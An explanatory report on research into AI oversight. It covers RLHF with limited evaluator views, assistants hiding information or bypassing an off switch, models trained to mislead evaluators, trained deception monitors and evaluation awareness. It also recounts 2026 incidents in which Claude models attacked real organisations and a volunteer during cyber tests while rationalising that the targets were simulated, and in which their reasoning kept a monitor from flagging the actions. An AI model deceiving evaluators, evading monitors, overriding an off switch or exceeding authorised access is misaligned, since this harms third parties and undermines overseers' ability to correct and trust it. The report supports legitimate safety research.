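Some ambiguity can remain even if the program has a perfect model of the evaluator. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average of their values. The true value is 10 in both cases, but the feedback would be the same if success were worth 30 with errors suppressed and −10 with errors shown. An agent trained on those values would learn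 to suppress errors.

Lang and colleagues tested this approach with simulated evaluators in four small settings. RLHF that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was ambiguous. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

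The harder assumption is that the training program knows the true features. Using the method on flawed code requires something that can detect the flaws the evaluator misses. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a very capable AI model, and adapting a copy of the model to imitate what a person would believe. The result would be good enough if it could represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model allows and left no ambiguity of its own, even if it did not match the evaluator's concepts exactly. They have not tested the proposal, and they call imitating human beliefs its most speculative part.

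### When free information cannot hurt

RLHF rewards an agent for looking good, so it is not surprising that the agent hides things. One might expect an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants to show the user everything. A well-known theorem seems to support this: a single decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. If U(a) is the value of action a and o is the observation, then

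Σ P(o) max_a E[U(a) | o] ≥ max_a E[U(a)]

The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the observation, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without it. The inequality holds because the decision-maker can always ignore o and choose as they would have without it. In the factory, a program that gives even odds that the machine is sound expects to earn 0 whether it ships or scraps. If it reads the sensor first and ships only when the sensor shows "sound", it expects to earn 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 a day.

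The theorem assumes that the decision-maker updates correctly and then picks the best action, and that observing changes nothing else. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a second party controls the information. In its model, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, and each may see things that the other doesn't.

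They say that an action interferes with observations if another available action would affect the world and the immediate reward in the same way but give the person strictly more information. "Strictly more" means one could produce the less informative observation by deleting or scrambling parts of the more informative one, but not the reverse. They find three reasons why a perfectly well-meaning assistant might interfere.

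### Hiding things to pass on private knowledge

A user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software, but it can't say so and can only remove versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the user always succeeds.

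Removing a version counts as interference, because the user could learn more about what is available from the full list. But every optimal pair of policies in this game requires it. The value-of-information theorem still holds, because the assistant's choice of what to remove is informative. A user who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list.

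Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, based on how much a person who knew the assistant's policy could learn. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this kind of interference. The argument extends the one for a single decision-maker. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the person can scramble the extra information and act as before, so the two of them do no worse.

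If the assistant can message the user, it can say which versions are compatible instead of editing the list. This assumes that messages take no time or effort and that the user understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail at times.

An assistant with no private knowledge never needs to interfere in this way. In another example, an installation works half the time, and the user can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. With logging off, the user should not run the experiment and gets 0. An assistant that turns logging on raises the expected reward to 0.5, so the optimal assistant reveals errors that an agent trained with RLHF might hide.

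### Misleading someone to learn what they want

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person values. Suppose a user often runs jobs on a shared group of computers, some built around graphics chips and others around ordinary processors. She cares a lot about which kind she gets and a little about the brand of processor, but the assistant doesn't know her preferences. Today, the only two computers available are built around ordinary processors.

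If the assistant describes the computers accurately, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters more. If it falsely labels one as having graphics chips, her choice shows which kind she wants. She might get the wrong brand today, but the assistant will make better choices whenever it later picks a computer for her. Even if she knew the assistant's policy, the false label would not give her useful information about the computers, so this is interference by both definitions.

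Here the incentive comes from the user's habit of choosing whatever is best for her now. She could instead use a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers graphics chips, but she and the assistant would have to agree on it beforehand. Telling the assistant what she wants would be simpler. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the user and the assistant can freely tell each other everything they know, some optimal pair of policies needs neither interference nor codes.

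### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The third reason is human error. A user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page says which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. Either is enough to make the right choice.

Suppose the user makes mistakes in the way the RLHF model assumes, with β = 1. After reading the summary, she chooses between a setting with an expected value of 4 and one worth 0. She picks the better setting 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93. After reading the full page, she almost always picks the better setting when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. This lowers her average to 3.86, so the assistant should show her the summary.

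This doesn't contradict the theory about free information, because the user doesn't always pick the best action. Communication would not help, since neither party has private knowledge to share. The advantage is small and depends on a model in which people become careless when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues did not test it on people.

### The cost of hiding useful options

Emmons and colleagues used a simulation to weigh the benefits of interference against the information it destroys. A person chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first number for each product. The assistant sees some of the second numbers and can hide products before the person chooses. Its best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

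If the assistant sees two of the second numbers, the average payoffs for the two extreme kinds of person are:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the highest number they see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If a person chooses at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, in effect making the choice itself. If the person chooses carefully, it should hide only the product it rates lowest. The simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, showed the same pattern between these extremes. They also showed that an assistant with no private knowledge should hide nothing, and that the more it knows, the more it should hide, up to a point.

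### An off switch and incomplete information

An assistant that knows things its user doesn't may also have a reason to act without permission. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, waiting is always an optimal choice.

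Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove the assumption that the person knows everything. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its deletion code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

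| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so she allows it only with version 2.0. The overall average payoff is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and waiting for the user only when the code is modern. The user then lets the modern code run with version 2.0, where it is worth 5, and switches the assistant off with version 1.0, which raises the overall average to 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies, even though both parties want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational.

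If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can communicate everything it observes, the other can safely make all the decisions. Likewise, the assistant can always wait if the user knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the user knows.

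Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can unexpectedly make the assistant wait less often. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can do the same. Extra information or communication never reduces the best payoff they can achieve together, but neither reliably makes the assistant more likely to respect the off switch.

The game assumes that there is only one step, that asking the person carries no penalty, and that the assistant shares her goals. The last assumption matters most in practice, because a person who sees an assistant bypass the switch cannot tell from this alone whether it was helping her or pursuing some other aim.

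### Early evidence from language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effects of limited evaluation in ordinary training. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. In one task, the models answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for their answers. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, the models wrote code, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run it.

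For the reading task, the researchers trained models with two different reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they imitated the evaluators' habit of running a few easy tests by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest ones. After training, approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points on the reading task and 14.3 on programming, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

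| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | increase of 18.3 points |

The trained models supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. This fits the theory of deceptive inflation, although the evaluators were limited more by time than by access. With an hour for each answer, they might have caught many of the errors.

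Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when given a trigger, and the detector could tell its flawed programs from its normal ones almost perfectly. On the models in this study, the detector did no better than chance. Success at finding deception that researchers planted is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find misleading behaviour that arises from ordinary training.

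### Training a monitor alongside the agent

If the problem is that the evaluator sees too little, one remedy is to have another model read the full record. A fixed monitor may not be enough, because an agent trained against it can learn to evade it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe a method that trains the monitor too:

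1. The agent does a task and earns a reward based on what the evaluator sees.
2. The monitor reads everything the agent did. It either reports no deception or makes an accusation, quoting the behaviour and the evidence and explaining how one supports the other.
3. A fixed verifier checks that the quotations appear in the record, then judges whether they support the accusation.
4. The monitor gains reward for accusations the verifier accepts and loses reward for bad ones. The agent pays a penalty for each accepted accusation.

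In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, a correct accusation earns the monitor c, a correct report of no deception earns 0, and any other report earns −c. They prove that with a perfect verifier, in equilibrium the monitor always reports correctly and the agent never deceives, if some optimal policy is honest and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from misleading the evaluator. A similar result holds with an imperfect verifier if its average score for any report is always off by less than c/2, because correct reports then still earn more than incorrect ones.

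They tested the method on three tasks. In role-play, the agent had made a mistake or had a hidden motive, and a user asked about it. In the other two, it answered questions or shopped online and had access to forbidden tools that made the task easier. The results for Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three models tested, were:

| Training | Deceptive replies in role-play | Questions answered correctly without the forbidden tool | Shopping tasks completed without forbidden tools |
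|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Reward for apparent success | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives only a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that makes accusations | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Trained monitor | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| Smaller trained monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

The trained monitor beat the strongest alternative by an average of 26.0 percentage points in role-play, 15.3 on questions and 39.8 on shopping across the three models. The fixed monitors caught simple deception at first, but the agents found excuses that got past them, and training reinforced those excuses. For instance, an agent that recommended expensive brands to earn secret commissions learned to claim that those brands were higher quality. The smaller monitor had only 3 billion parameters, so in these tests a monitor could supervise a more capable agent.

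Without the check on quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's false accusations, and the agent went on using the forbidden tool almost every time. With all the checks in place, the estimated error ranged from 0.18c to 0.49c, depending on the model used as verifier. The highest figure is only just within the theoretical limit. These estimates are averages over many reports, whereas the theorem requires the error to be within the limit for every possible report.

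The role-play figures are uncertain, and the 7.2% has a reported margin of about 18 points either way. The method also relies on a complete record of what the agent did. In the question and shopping tasks, that record included every use of a clearly labelled forbidden tool, which made deception easier for the monitor to detect than if it had left no trace in the record.

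## Language-model agents' beliefs about whether their environment is real

A language-model agent knows its surroundings only through its prompt and the output of its tools. Developers train and test such agents largely in simulations, where files, websites and people may be invented. An action that is harmless in a simulation can be a crime outside it, so it matters whether an agent can tell if it is in one.

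Suppose an agent's prompt says that it is in a simulation, and the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that this is true. It then sees three independent signs, each five times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. Together they multiply the odds of a real system by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so

P(real | three signs) = 125 / (125 + 99) ≈ 0.56

After one sign, the probability is only about 5%, so an agent can reasonably dismiss a single surprise. But it would be wrong to explain away each sign separately and return to odds of 99 to 1 every time.

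The signs are weaker evidence if some simulations are very realistic. Suppose one simulation in ten shows all three signs as often as a real system does, while the other nine are as before. The signs then multiply the odds of a real system by only about 9.3, which makes its probability about 9%. More signs of the same kind would hardly help, because all the signs together can never multiply the odds by more than ten.

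Even a small probability that a system is real can be a good reason to stop. If an action would earn 1 unit of reward in a simulation but do 100 units of harm in a real system, it is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is real is below 1/101. The agent starts with a probability of 1/100, so it should hold back even before it sees any evidence. An agent can therefore go wrong by misreading the evidence or by disregarding the harm it might do.

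### Four incidents and two explanations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret hidden on a machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models with internet access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

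Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the false prompt led the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Test environments often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that the exercise had ended.

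In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said about them. It now identified two failings: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could do harm). It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did.

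### The evidence of bias

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It published harmful software on a public site and gained access to a real security company's database, while repeatedly saying that it was in a simulation. Early on, it noted that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

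Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly read only 1% of them that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

This gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because the copies had not seen the prompt. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation can recognise a sign of reality and still think a simulation more likely. But the model received many such signs over a long run, and it never seriously revisited its conclusion.

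Its answers to questions are stronger evidence. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers soon after it committed to publishing the software, but in close to zero by the time it published. Most of the tool outputs looked real when judged separately, so a model that updated correctly would have acknowledged the possibility more often over time.

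The model's answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described a question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

### Changing the evidence without changing the action

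To find out whether the model's stated belief guided its actions, Anthropic edited the record and let the model continue from there. When the edit added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs.

A more explicit edit, with a direct statement in a tool output that the target was live on the public internet, did stop the model from continuing by its original route in every run. In 22% of runs, however, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

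A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that momentum from the model's recent activity contributed to its biased reading of the evidence.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity, which can represent beliefs that the output doesn't show. One tool translates this activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the translation described something real. The translations can contain made-up details, so the company treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

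### How the models differed

Anthropic studied two other models in similar depth. One was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, and the other was the older Claude Opus 4.7:

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it said about its target | Simulated | Simulated, until late in the run | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Did it test whether the internet was real? | Not systematically | Yes, at length | No |
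| Evidence judged real in isolation, and during the run | 79%, 1% | 66%, 31% | Not reported |
| What reliably stopped it in replays | A plain statement that the target was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A note from the operator forbidding access |

The research model had some grounds for suspicion, such as replies that came back implausibly fast, but it reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. In the original run it eventually recognised a real company and stopped, which Anthropic described in July as an encouraging sign. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

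When the researchers added an instruction that the same model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always did so within four turns of finding that its assigned target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end an impossible task eight times, but a fault in the surrounding software prevented it.

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but was wrong about another hidden fact, whether it had permission to enter. In 75% of its answers, it said that it did. Further evidence that the company was real had no effect, while a banner forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

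### Replications and monitors

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the tests that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake, and in this case it was right. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them would attack a real system.

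Mythos 5's explanations could also have misled the people supervising it. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the original run, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

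The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had its own incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get harmful code into a volunteer's software project, but the volunteer refused it.

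This time, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, so a mistaken belief that it was unavailable could not explain the behaviour. Some prompts wrongly suggested that the task could not be solved within its intended limits, but the agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. UK AISI said at first that it couldn't tell how far the agents had believed the scenario was fictional.

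*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. Software that runs long tasks periodically replaces the full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, making it increasingly clear that the volunteer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

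With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

Anthropic's plain statement had stopped the model from using its original route, but these 16 clarifications did not stop it. Timing could explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan. The clarifications were in a summary of work already done, when the model was about to submit its code. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

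### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the volunteer was real, and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than the other models, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

Several of these arguments make mistakes about conditional probability. The most common was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its owner must be an AI agent. Many human programmers use such assistants, so this hardly changes the odds. Another was that the project matched the theme of the exercise. But the model had found the project by searching for that theme, so the project would have matched whether or not its owner was real. This is naive updating, because the model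 ignored the protocol that produced its evidence, which was its own search.

Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that a responsible test would never require an attack on a real person, so the person must be simulated. This assumes that the test required the attack.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may favour models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them continue. Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed, because milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of its models' training episodes but did not become more common as training went on.

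### Inferring belief from stated reasoning

In both sets of experiments, stronger evidence about whether its environment was real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. This counts against the simplest reading of its reasoning, that it sincerely but wrongly believed it was in a simulation, because convincing it otherwise should then have changed its behaviour. The observers also couldn't infer its belief from its actions, because it often acted the same way whichever belief it expressed.

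The model may have known the truth and hidden it. Or it may have had no settled belief, and given different answers depending on whether it was working on the task or responding to a question. The second explanation would account for why its answers changed with the wording and timing of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to its details.

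The wording of the question also mattered for other models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that continuing would harm a real person. When they were asked only whether the volunteer was real, this inconsistency was clear in three of them.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, a designer who relies on stated reasoning would have no stated belief to interpret.

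### How well models recognise tests

All these incidents took place during tests, and the models usually knew they were being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". They often measure it by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

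In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 ordinary conversations or coding sessions. The models' AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These models were not the most recent ones in the incident studies.

The wrong set of questions can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. The AUROC also depends on which model wrote the ordinary conversations, since every model in one comparison rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least like tests.

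Models can also be good at ranking tests above ordinary conversations and still suspect tests too often. In that comparison, models said that conversations from ordinary use were tests about half the time. Asking the question may have made them more suspicious. The AUROC would not change if asking raised the scores for tests and ordinary conversations equally.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six smaller models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best point in each network, the pattern separated them with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness, and the pattern was almost useless for predicting which answers would give one.

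Larger models are often more open about suspecting that their environment isn't real. In a set of 100 simulated security scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. The tasks were long and gave a model many chances to notice something odd, so the contrast with the smaller models may be due as much to the task as to size.

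### Does awareness change behaviour?

An agent that suspects its environment isn't real may do harm it would otherwise avoid, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well. These similar suspicions can therefore make a model look worse or better in a test than it would be in ordinary use.

Anthropic's replication fits the first pattern, since the model took harmful actions only when it called something fake. The UK study found signs of the second. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs across the 100 scenarios, and in only 2% did it consider that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended). Later Claude models tried to deliver the code in at most 1% of runs but suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models are safer or just better at recognising the test.

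The two groups' results also differ greatly for the same models. Anthropic's replication gave 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, while the UK scenarios gave 1% and 0.3%. This is partly because Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as creating a false identity, while the UK group counted only attempts to deliver the code. The scenarios and the automated auditors also differed.

Comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of awareness of being tested, because newer models differ in many other ways. Changing a model's internal activity directly is a better test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which such changes altered both awareness and safety-related behaviour, though their own study measured only whether models could recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the internal "test" pattern increased how much models talked about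 being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. It is unclear how much awareness affects the behaviour of the most capable models in long tasks.

### Testing with real conversations

Designers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed:

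1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Count how often its replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and use that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real use and compare.

The method was tested on four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. In these tests, the new models showed about as much evaluation awareness as in real use, and much less than in traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's older test prompts, its predictions were right 92% of the time, while those from the older prompts were right 54% of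 the time.

Forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one form of cheating per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. For that release, assuming the same rates as the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many of the rates had barely changed.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools whose output depends on outside conditions. This is a serious limitation for agents because each command they run needs a believable result, whereas a chatbot's next reply needs only the conversation so far. The method also normally tests a single reply, whereas Mythos 5 went wrong over hundreds of actions. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools, including in OpenAI's own agentic work.

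### The designer's dilemma

In an obviously artificial test, an agent may behave well only because it recognises the test, or badly only because it knows nobody can get hurt. A realistic test avoids both problems. But agents that train in realistic simulations, or learn about them from published accounts, also learn that a realistic website or a plausible stranger may be staged. In the opening example, making one simulation in ten fully realistic reduced the final probability that the system was real from 56% to 9%.

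A perfect simulation would be ideal for measurement, but as with the factory's crossed wires, the agent would have only its prior for judging whether its environment was real. If nearly everything the agent encountered in training was simulated, that prior will be badly wrong once people use the agent for real work.

Anthropic suggests that this may have happened to its models. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly each time, that a website or application was simulated. Models sometimes carry this idea into real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

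Designers could truthfully tell agents whenever a system is real, but agents could then recognize every test by the absence of that statement. If designers also made the statement in tests, it would be false there, and agents that discovered this would have less reason to believe it elsewhere.

Another approach is to make good behaviour depend less on whether the agent believes its environment is real. Designers can state clearly which systems the agent may use, a limit it can respect whether the environment is real or simulated. They can also train it to stop when it can't finish a task within that limit. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises of this kind, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. That version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model,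 which had trained without these exercises.

That comparison used 12 simulated scenarios, so the better score could be partly due to a better ability to recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. Mythos 5 also said that real people were not real.
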